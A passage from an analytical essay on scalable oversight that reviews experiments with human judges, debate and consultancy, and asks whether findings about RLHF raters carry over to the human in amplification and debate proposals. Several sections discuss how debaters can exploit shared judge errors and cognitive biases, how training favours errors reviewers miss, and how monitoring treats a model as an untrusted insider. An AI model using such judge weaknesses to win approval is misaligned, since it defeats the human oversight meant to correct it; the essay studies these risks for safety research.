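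The players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many of the unsolved problems probably received about as much time as one person would have needed. Goldhaber and Evans caution that they made no rigorous comparison with solo work, and that players might have improved with practice.

Players spent much of their time catching up. One player recalled ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On the problem with the longest chain, 41 people worked for nearly seven hours in total, and a one-line bug remained at the end. If catching up took eight minutes of each turn, those 41 people had a total of only 82 minutes for new work. Finding a bug is also hard to hand over as a small job, because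 it often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

### Judges who saw a few sentences

Ought's next experiments limited what people could read. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a version in which a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters, or about 110 words. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer, one honest and the other plausible but wrong. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and neither could misquote the review. Each question started another round of the same game, in which a new judge decided which expert's reply was honest. Judges at the lowest level had to choose without asking any questions.

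These trees of questions grow quickly. If every judge asked all six questions, three further levels would require 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 more judgements. One real tree ran for over two months, with 22 people completing 195 assignments, and still produced no answer to the original question. Ought had earlier switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them check answers in pieces, partly because producing them took extremely large trees, but checking had the same problem. Ought had hoped that players would discover good questioning strategies by trying to win, but concluded that a few people would need to work on strategies full time. Ought did not show that judges could reliably identify the honest expert.

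Ought (2020) then ran a simpler experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An Ought employee read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The employee supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotes, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw one step, such as a smaller claim with its quotes, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. The overall claim passed only if every step passed.

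| What the judges saw | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0 of 26 | 2 of 25 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 2 of 26 | 9 of 25 | 65% |
| The full argument, one step per judgement | 1 of 25 | 10 of 24 | 69% |

The results in the last two rows are too close to show that splitting the argument into more steps let limited people judge harder claims, which is its purpose. Judges in the last row could also see more text on some steps. Ought's priority was to avoid false positives. There were few, but the judges also rejected most of the true claims.

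Both results depend on how Ought combined the judgements, and it chose the rule for each row after seeing the data. For the full argument, a step failed if roughly the most doubtful judge gave it less than a 23% chance. The average argument received about 32 judgements, so a single sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. When Ought instead required about three quarters of the judges to think each step more likely than not, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed. A veto lets one judge who notices a flaw reject a claim that a majority would have passed, but it also lets one mistaken judge reject sound work.

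In eight of the nine false positives under the second rule, judges overlooked missing evidence. The people arguing against a claim could only supply quotes, so they could not point out that something was absent. For the heat-pump answer, they could not have pointed out that it never mentions radiators.

Short quotes could also mislead. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The judge saw the reviewer's words "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which seemed to support it. The whole review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered. Ought describes such cases as ones where the false claim has a probability above 0.6 given only the quote, but below 0.1 given the whole text as well. A perfectly careful judge who sees only the quote should therefore lean towards the wrong answer.

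Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, a tool for forecasters (Ought 2020). Its reports describe problems that likely led to the change. The trees had grown too large to finish, judges disagreed widely about the same step, and deeper arguments had not clearly helped. Ought had also always planned to automate its participants' work.

### Written arguments under a timer

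In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of debate using the long passages from QuALITY. They hired writers to read each passage and argue for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three supporting quotes. Half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer.

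The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the whole passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the quotes from both sides, and some saw the passage, the quotes and the arguments. Clicking a quote took the judge to its place in the passage. Judges were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the quotes, and adding the arguments did not help.

How judges used their time may be one reason. At full length, two arguments come to about 170 words, or 40 seconds of reading. But the median judge took only 3 seconds longer with arguments (57 seconds) than without them (54), so judges must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the passage. Judges who said in a survey that they read the arguments did no better than those who said they ignored them.

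However, time may not have been the main obstacle. In a pilot, changing the limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tried again with more time in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They added counter-arguments, kept the better half of 32 judges, and allowed five minutes per judgement. In the pilot, the better judges had typically spent about two minutes with the passage after reading the arguments, so five minutes was enough for most of what they wanted to do, but not for reading the whole passage.

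Judges could also abstain. In the later rounds, Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that abstaining was the better choice for anyone less than 75% sure, instead of 60%. The results after the counter-arguments were:

| Help | Abstain if less than | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotes, arguments and counter-arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
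| Quotes | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotes, arguments and counter-arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either rule. As in the DeepMind fact-checking study, people did well with quotes and gained nothing from longer text that gave them a conclusion.

Under the stricter rule, the share of questions that judges with quotes alone answered fell by about 12 percentage points. Roughly two thirds of the withheld answers would have been right, compared with about four fifths if the judges had abstained at random. The judges therefore had some sense of when they were wrong, but not much. A "cannot assess" button for RLHF raters would probably remove many good labels along with the bad ones.

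### Debaters who know the passage

The results were better when judges could not read the passage at all. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) compared debate, in which debaters who knew the text argued for opposing answers, with consultancy, in which a single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates and needed less information to decide. More skilled debaters made debate more accurate and consultancy less so. This is encouraging for the proposal because developers would use debate with increasingly skilled AI systems.

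Khan and colleagues also found in 2024 that debate beat this kind of consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). But this consultancy is a weak baseline, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it is right only half the time. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it has reached itself, as an ordinary assistant does. If the AI is right 90% of the time, so is a judge who always believes it.

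*Confirmation bias* tested forms of assistance against a baseline of open consultancy in two studies with human judges, and none had an overall advantage. It adds that no publicly reported method of this kind had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the consultant was a modern frontier model. The paper limits its pessimism to cases where the model is already highly accurate, but those are the cases where a developer would most want to use it.

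Consultancy with assigned answers is still useful because it represents an AI that tries to persuade people of something false, which open consultancy with an honest model does not test. Debate's advantage over assigned-answer consultancy shows that hearing the other side protects a judge from a dishonest expert, but not that a judge with two debaters would do better than one who asked a good model for its opinion.

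### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments use factual questions instead of stories, and on these questions judges lack knowledge and may already have an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people on Prolific who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, both groups were more accurate after a debate, with the clearest benefit for people with mainstream views. When people with mainstream views stayed wrong, their confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and by 9.9% after a debate.

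*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed about ten scientific and technological discoveries before they heard any argument. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The percentages are consistent with 92 judgements for debate and 80 for consultancy. If those are the counts, the debate judges went from 38 right answers to 53, and the consultancy judges from 41 to 39. The debate judges started ten points lower, which left them more room to improve, and finished nine points ahead, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but in its own test the change was not distinguishable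 from chance (p = 1.0).

Recording a judge's starting belief is still a useful improvement, because otherwise a researcher can't tell whether the judge learned something or already knew the answer. A developer could do the same with RLHF raters by asking for their quick first impression of the heat-pump answers.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), also from this month, is less favourable to human judges. Researchers manipulated debates to exploit known biases in human reasoning. Of 297 judges of manipulated debates, 86 rated their confidence 6 or 7, the highest ratings. The most confident judges were right less than half the time. People with experience of judging or taking part in debates were no more accurate than others, and people familiar with the bias in question followed it just as often as those who weren't.

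This experiment suggests that picking confident or experienced judges, or teaching judges the names of the biases, isn't enough to solve problems like the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues. It doesn't rule out that training could help if people practise on manipulated debates and learn from their mistakes.

### Hidden text and short time

The designs limit the human in different ways.

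| Experiment | Main limit | Information in view | Question asked | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber and Evans | 10 minutes per turn | The whole problem and all earlier work | What can you add? | Notes and code from earlier players |
| Ought, 2019 | 650 characters of text | Short extracts and the experts' replies | Which expert is honest? | Two experts, one of them dishonest, and other judges |
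| Ought, 2020 | One step of an argument | A claim and the evidence for and against it | How likely is this step to hold? | Quotes chosen by people who had read the review |
| Parrish and colleagues, first study | 90 seconds | The whole passage | Which answer is right? | Quotes, with or without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, second study | 5 minutes | The whole passage | Which answer is right? | The same, plus counter-arguments |
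| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | No access to the passage | The exchange | Which answer is right? | Two debaters or one consultant |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Lay knowledge and existing beliefs | The exchange | Is this claim true? | A debate or one consultant |

Hiding text from a rater and shortening her time can produce the same score, but extra time can't make up for evidence she never sees. In the search model from the section on time per item, with a ceiling of 60% and a search rate of 0.2 per minute, a rater who can see everything finds 30% of the flaws in about three and a half minutes. With another three and a half minutes, she reaches 45%. If half of the material is hidden, and this hides half of the flaws she could have recognised, her ceiling falls to 30% and she stays below it however long she works.

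A quote also helps the two kinds of judge differently. It gives a judge who can't see the text new evidence, which raises the highest accuracy she can reach. A hurried judge who has the text learns where to look, so she finds relevant passages faster, and she can also read the sentences around the quote. Parrish and colleagues' judges could click on a misleading quote to see its context, whereas Ought's judges could not discover that the "kids" in the film were adults unless someone showed them another quote.

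Different baselines may explain why arguments didn't help judges in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, while debate looked useful in the later ones. A judge who can't read the passage and has no help can only guess, so even a little reliable information is an improvement. Parrish and colleagues used a much stronger baseline, in which judges already had the passage and the best quotes from both sides.

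The experiments also differed in their debaters, their judges and how much the two could interact, so this explanation is only plausible. To test it, researchers could use the same questions and debaters with four groups of judges, who would work with or without the passage and under a short or long time limit. If the explanation is right, hearing the debate should help most in the groups without the passage. If it helped just as much in the groups with the passage, the 2022 failures would probably be due to the quality of the arguments or the lack of a real exchange.

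## Do findings about raters carry over to the human in oversight proposals?

The argument that raters are evidence about amplification, HCH and debate has four premises:

1. A rater is a person who answers one question under tight limits of time and information.
2. The bounded human unit in the proposals is the same kind of thing.
3. Raters miss many flaws and share some of their errors.
4. The unit will therefore do the same, and its errors will carry over into any scheme built from it.

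If all four premises are true, developers already have years of discouraging evidence about oversight schemes they have hardly tried. The premises about raters are better supported than the ones about the unit.

### How far the evidence about raters goes

Raters work under tight time limits, but these limits don't explain all of their mistakes. OpenAI's code reviewers found fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT despite taking about 50 minutes per item, and the DeepMind fact-checkers made errors by following the AI even though they had time to check. Giving the human in an oversight proposal more time may therefore not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

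The question "Which answer is better?" also combines several questions. To answer it properly, the heat-pump rater would have to settle about ten factual claims and then weigh them. The human judge in a debate might get only one of those claims, so a rater's score on the whole comparison is weak evidence of how well she would judge a single claim.

Good evidence shows that raters miss many flaws, though most of the measurements involve models from 2024 or earlier. How often raters make the same errors is less certain. Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked errors in confident answers, but uneven difficulty explains the DeepMind voting results as well as shared error does. This gap is important for the proposals because shared errors do far more damage than random ones when a scheme combines many answers.

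### Where the human in the proposals differs

The two jobs differ in at least seven ways, some of which make raters too gloomy a guide and some too rosy.

| | Rater | Human in the proposals | As a guide, raters are probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the task | Whole answers | A fragment or one disputed claim | Too gloomy about single facts, too rosy about flaws spread across the whole |
| Pay and motive | Often works against a timer | Someone trying to help; pay unspecified | Too gloomy |
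| Selection and training | Often brief | As thorough as the developer chooses | Too gloomy |
| Help | A web search, sometimes an AI assistant | Assistants, critics or debaters for each question | Too gloomy if the help is honest |
| Freshness | May be tired by the fortieth item | Possibly a fresh copy for each question | Too gloomy |
| Inputs | Mostly ordinary model outputs | Possibly arguments designed to fool this person | Too rosy |
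| Difficulty | Mostly everyday questions | Possibly questions that divide experts | Too rosy |

Whether findings about raters carry over depends heavily on how much the human sees at once. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders (2018) identified two versions of the human in Paul Christiano's writing. The high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, can read whatever fits into that time, and mainly has to be trying to help. This overseer is fairly similar to a rater. The low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a small, finite set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10^8 possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10^30 probably unsafe. Those sizes correspond to inputs of roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English.

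Such tiny inputs are a security measure. Some text, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn one copy of the overseer against its task, and that copy could pass the text on to others. With only 10^8 possible inputs, people could in principle work through every one in advance. At 15 minutes each, this would take 25 million hours, or about 12,500 people working full time for a year. The table of inputs and responses could then replace the human. Results from hurried raters are almost irrelevant to this version, because its designers could spend as long as they liked on each entry.

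It has a different weakness because someone who sees only ten words of answer A can't sense that it is a sales pitch, as someone who reads all of it might. William Saunders concludes that such a system would learn explicit rules for reasoning, which people would first have to work out, rather than really learning to reason from humans. This made him more nervous about whether the approach would work.

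William Saunders reads Christiano's approach as aiming for an agent about as capable as some known learning algorithm that isn't aligned with human wishes, without promising that the agent will never misunderstand an instruction or cause a catastrophe. A rater who misses the expired subsidy but is honestly trying to help would still meet the main requirement for the unit. Missed flaws are therefore stronger evidence about how capable the resulting system would be than about whether it would work against its users.

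The human in an oversight proposal could also judge better than a typical rater. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that most social science studies people as they are, whereas a developer can select people, train them and drop those who judge badly. They compare this to forecasting, where Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still there one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope developers can find or train "superjudges" in a similar way.

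The evidence for this is mixed so far. Practice raised the DeepMind raters' accuracy by nearly eight points, but in this month's experiment on manipulated debates, people with debating experience were no more accurate than others. Forecasters also find out who was right once the event happens, whereas a judge may never find out if the question has no known answer. This makes good judges harder to train and identify.

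Careful selection is also harder on a large scale. Irving and Askell can't rule out that training would take tens of millions of short interactions, spread across up to tens of thousands of people. Ten million interactions of 15 minutes each would take 2.5 million hours, or 250 hours from each of 10,000 people. At the $15 an hour that raters reported, wages would come to $37.5 million, which a large AI developer could easily afford. With five specialists per question at $100 an hour each, they would come to $1.25 billion. A project of that size would probably have deadlines and quotas, so its judges would work much as raters do now.

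The proposals also treat the human as something that can be copied and reset. In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a questioner can return to any earlier state of an agent and send it a new message, though the document lists as a problem that humans don't work this way. A developer can reset a model that imitates a human, so the model won't be tired on its fortieth question. But if the human regularly trusts confident payback figures, the model will probably do the same every time the scheme uses it.

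Human overseers could do much worse than findings about raters suggest if the outputs they review are adversarial. Training for approval already favours errors that reviewers miss, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect this to be a serious problem when AI agents do safety research. They also expect agents to make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers therefore don't think to look for. For example, an agent might write a test for hidden bad intentions and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

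We don't know whether future models will go further and search for a judge's weak points. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, a keynote from October 2025, Geoffrey Irving described two possible worlds, one where alignment is a security problem with an adversary and another where it is a matter of steering training towards good behaviour. He said we don't know which world we are in. If there is an adversary, results from ordinary rating show only how people judge when nobody is trying to fool them.

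### How errors travel through a tree of questions

Even if the unit makes as many errors as a rater, their effect on the final answer depends on how the scheme combines the unit's answers. Some errors cancel out when answers are added. Suppose the scheme estimates the homeowner's heating needs by adding 20 estimates of similar size, one for each part of the house. If each estimate is typically off by 10%, independently and in either direction, the total is typically off by about 2%. But if everyone forgets that the house is draughty and guesses 10% too low, the total is also 10% too low.

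Other errors accumulate. Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 sub-answers, all of which must be right, and each is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 20 are right about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To reach 90%, each sub-answer would have to be right 99.5% of the time. With 100 sub-answers at 95% each, all would be right less than 1% of the time.

Cross-checking solves most of this problem if the errors are random. Suppose several people answer each sub-question and the scheme uses the majority answer. The table shows the chance that all 20 sub-answers are right, when each person is right 95% of the time:

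| Kind of error | One person per sub-question | Three people | Five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| Three in five shared by everyone | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| All shared by everyone | 36% | 36% | 36% |

In the middle row, everyone gets the same 3% of questions wrong, and random slips cause the remaining errors. Going from three people to five takes another ten hours of work at 15 minutes per answer and adds about one percentage point. No number of extra people would raise the figure above 54%.

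A check that uses different evidence can do better. The person who combines the replies might compare the calculated payback period with a neighbour's actual heating bills. If such checks find and correct half of the wrong sub-answers, the chance that all 20 are right rises from 36% to 60%, and if they correct nine in ten, it rises to 90%. (This assumes that they never replace a right answer with a wrong one.)

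A single mistaken assumption can also affect several sub-questions at once. Suppose the 20 sub-answers fall into four groups of five, and each group depends on one assumption that is right 95% of the time. If nothing else can go wrong, all 20 are right 81% of the time, so 36% was too pessimistic. But the errors are harder to notice, because five replies that all count the expired subsidy don't contradict each other.

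In debate, the judge rules on only one disputed step, which avoids the multiplication only if the opponent can't predict which steps the judge would get wrong. Suppose Alice's argument is sound and has 20 steps, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. If her opponent, Bob, attacks a step at random, Alice wins 95% of the time. If Bob knows which steps the judge would get wrong, Alice wins only when there are none, which is 36% of the time. Bob can learn to predict the judge's errors if most judges share them, but not if they are random.

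The unit could also decline to answer when it is unsure. Irving and Askell regard inaction as a fairly safe fallback, since it leaves people where they would be without a powerful AI system. But the larger the tree, the more likely it is to be missing an answer. If the unit declines one sub-question in ten at random, only 12% of trees with 20 sub-questions will be complete.

### When nobody knows where the errors are

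Irving has since worked on the systematic errors that voting can't remove. In a comment, he describes amplification and debate as shortcuts through a huge computation that one could in theory carry out in full by following every branch. Systematic human bias can make even the full computation unsafe, and then a faithful shortcut would be unsafe too. He thinks a better debate format might still compensate for some kinds of bias.

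One such format appears in Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, ε, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the human's answers to questions of his choice, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that survives any replacements Bob is allowed to make. For instance, she couldn't rest her whole case on one answer about a subsidy, but she might win if she also had evidence from heating bills.

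The protection depends on what counts as "all questions". Suppose people are right about 99% of the questions homeowners normally ask, and the 1% they get wrong are the questions about subsidies. Trained debaters might steer 80% of their disputes towards subsidies, and the human would then be wrong about 80% of the questions that reached her. Irving calls the everyday mix of questions the natural distribution and the mix that debaters produce the induced distribution. Raters' accuracy on everyday prompts is accuracy on something like the natural distribution, so even a perfect measurement of it wouldn't show that a debate is safe.

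Comments below the post raise two further problems. First, if subsidies make up 1% of all questions and ε is also 1%, Bob can replace every answer about subsidies. The format's protection against false conclusions would then also prevent Alice from establishing any true claim that depends on those answers. The second problem is how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. One reply suggests using teams with more expertise and more time, which may get more accurate answers. Another option in the same reply, described there as one that "isn't amazing", is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little.

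### Questions that stay hard after splitting

Splitting a question into a tree of smaller ones is useful only if the smaller ones are easier to judge than the original. Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) lists obstacles that "might totally kill my approach". One is that important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break up safely. Another is that amplification may make some kinds of error worse in ways that are hard to control.

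Bowkis and colleagues show what this could mean when people use AI agents to assess whether the next AI model is safe. One sub-question might be how well the results of an experiment on a specially built test model carry over to the model a company wants to release. Experts may disagree about that even when it is the only question they have to answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing schemes assume one person can give a clear and correct judgement on every sub-question. They accept that splitting still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but say that how far this holds for safety research is an open question.

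Combining the answers is difficult too. Evidence about safety is probabilistic, so unlike in a deductive argument, the conclusion can be false even if every step is right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that all suggest a model is safe. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being misleading, and the conclusion fails only if all ten are. If their errors are independent, the chance of failure is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that it is false and misleads them all, the chance is at least 5%. People could therefore judge each paper correctly and still be far too confident that the model is safe.

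Mistakes also matter more in oversight than in ordinary rating. Later labels or user complaints may expose a wrong preference label, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision. Splitting up tasks and giving people AI help might ease two of them, limited attention and limited expertise. It is harder to see how this would remove biased judgement or settle disputes about values, which are also on the list. (The fifth is limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.)

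Google DeepMind's response, a plan by Shah and colleagues, combines people with AI but doesn't rely on that combination alone. AI-assisted oversight is part of a first line of defence, which aims to train a model that doesn't pursue harmful goals. A second line treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if training has failed, so a mistake by the human overseer would not be enough to cause a disaster. The plan also assumes that AI abilities won't make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research that go into them, so that developers can test their methods and find wrong assumptions as they go.

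This is a reasonable answer to the claim that errors in the unit must ruin the whole scheme. The DeepMind fact-checking study also gives it some support, but combining people and the AI worked there because they made different errors. A monitor may not catch a mistake if both it and the model learned to accept that mistake from the same human judgements.

### Testing the human directly

Because raters differ in so many ways from the bounded human in oversight proposals, it would be better to test that human directly. Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that testing could begin before AI systems could debate well. In one informal trial they described, a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge chose the liar because of a misunderstanding about the question, and the honest debater never realised. In a second debate, the judge could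 ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

The trials show how easily a detail of the format can affect the result, though there were too few debates to establish how reliable judges are. The time allowed for judging was also close to the 15-minute unit. Judges were supposed to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes on a transcript of up to 3,000 words. Reading 3,000 words takes about 12 minutes, which leaves three to eight minutes to work out who is lying.

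Irving and Askell worried most that experiments with human debaters would make a scheme look safer than it is. People may be worse at lying than a trained AI system, and an experiment should measure how well judges do against the best possible debaters. Irving and Askell had more confidence in relative results, such as one debate format being more reliable than another. The same is probably true of rating studies. For example, the finding that quotes helped fact-checkers more than verdicts did is more likely to carry over to the human in oversight proposals than the exact accuracy of either group.

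Evidence from real use would be better still, but there may be none. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) wrote this month, in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, that there is no documented case of frontier AI companies using scalable oversight protocols (schemes like debate and amplification) in production. They make the statement in a short review of earlier work, in a paper on another subject, and don't describe a systematic search.

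Nothing in the work discussed so far contradicts them. OpenAI's critique studies and DeepMind's fact-checking study were experiments, and Shah and colleagues set out an approach for the future. In a 2026 interview, Tom Reed asked Irving how OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind planned to deal with misaligned superintelligence. Irving, whom 80,000 Hours introduces as chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said all three would use some character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring. He was predicting what they will do, not describing a system already in operation.

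The claim is plausible but hard to verify, because companies publish little about how they train their models. Whether it is true also depends on what counts as a protocol. It seems right for complete debate or amplification schemes, but it would be wrong if it covered every use of AI to help with oversight. Developers already use AI judges with written criteria to supply rewards, which is close to one ingredient of recursive reward modelling.

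Developers may also need schemes such as debate or amplification before their models produce work that experts can't understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before then. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI now writes at least 75% of their new code. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. If developers adopt these schemes to cope with the volume, the people inside them may have far less than 15 minutes for each question. Their work would then be more like that of raters with short deadlines than like the work the proposals describe.
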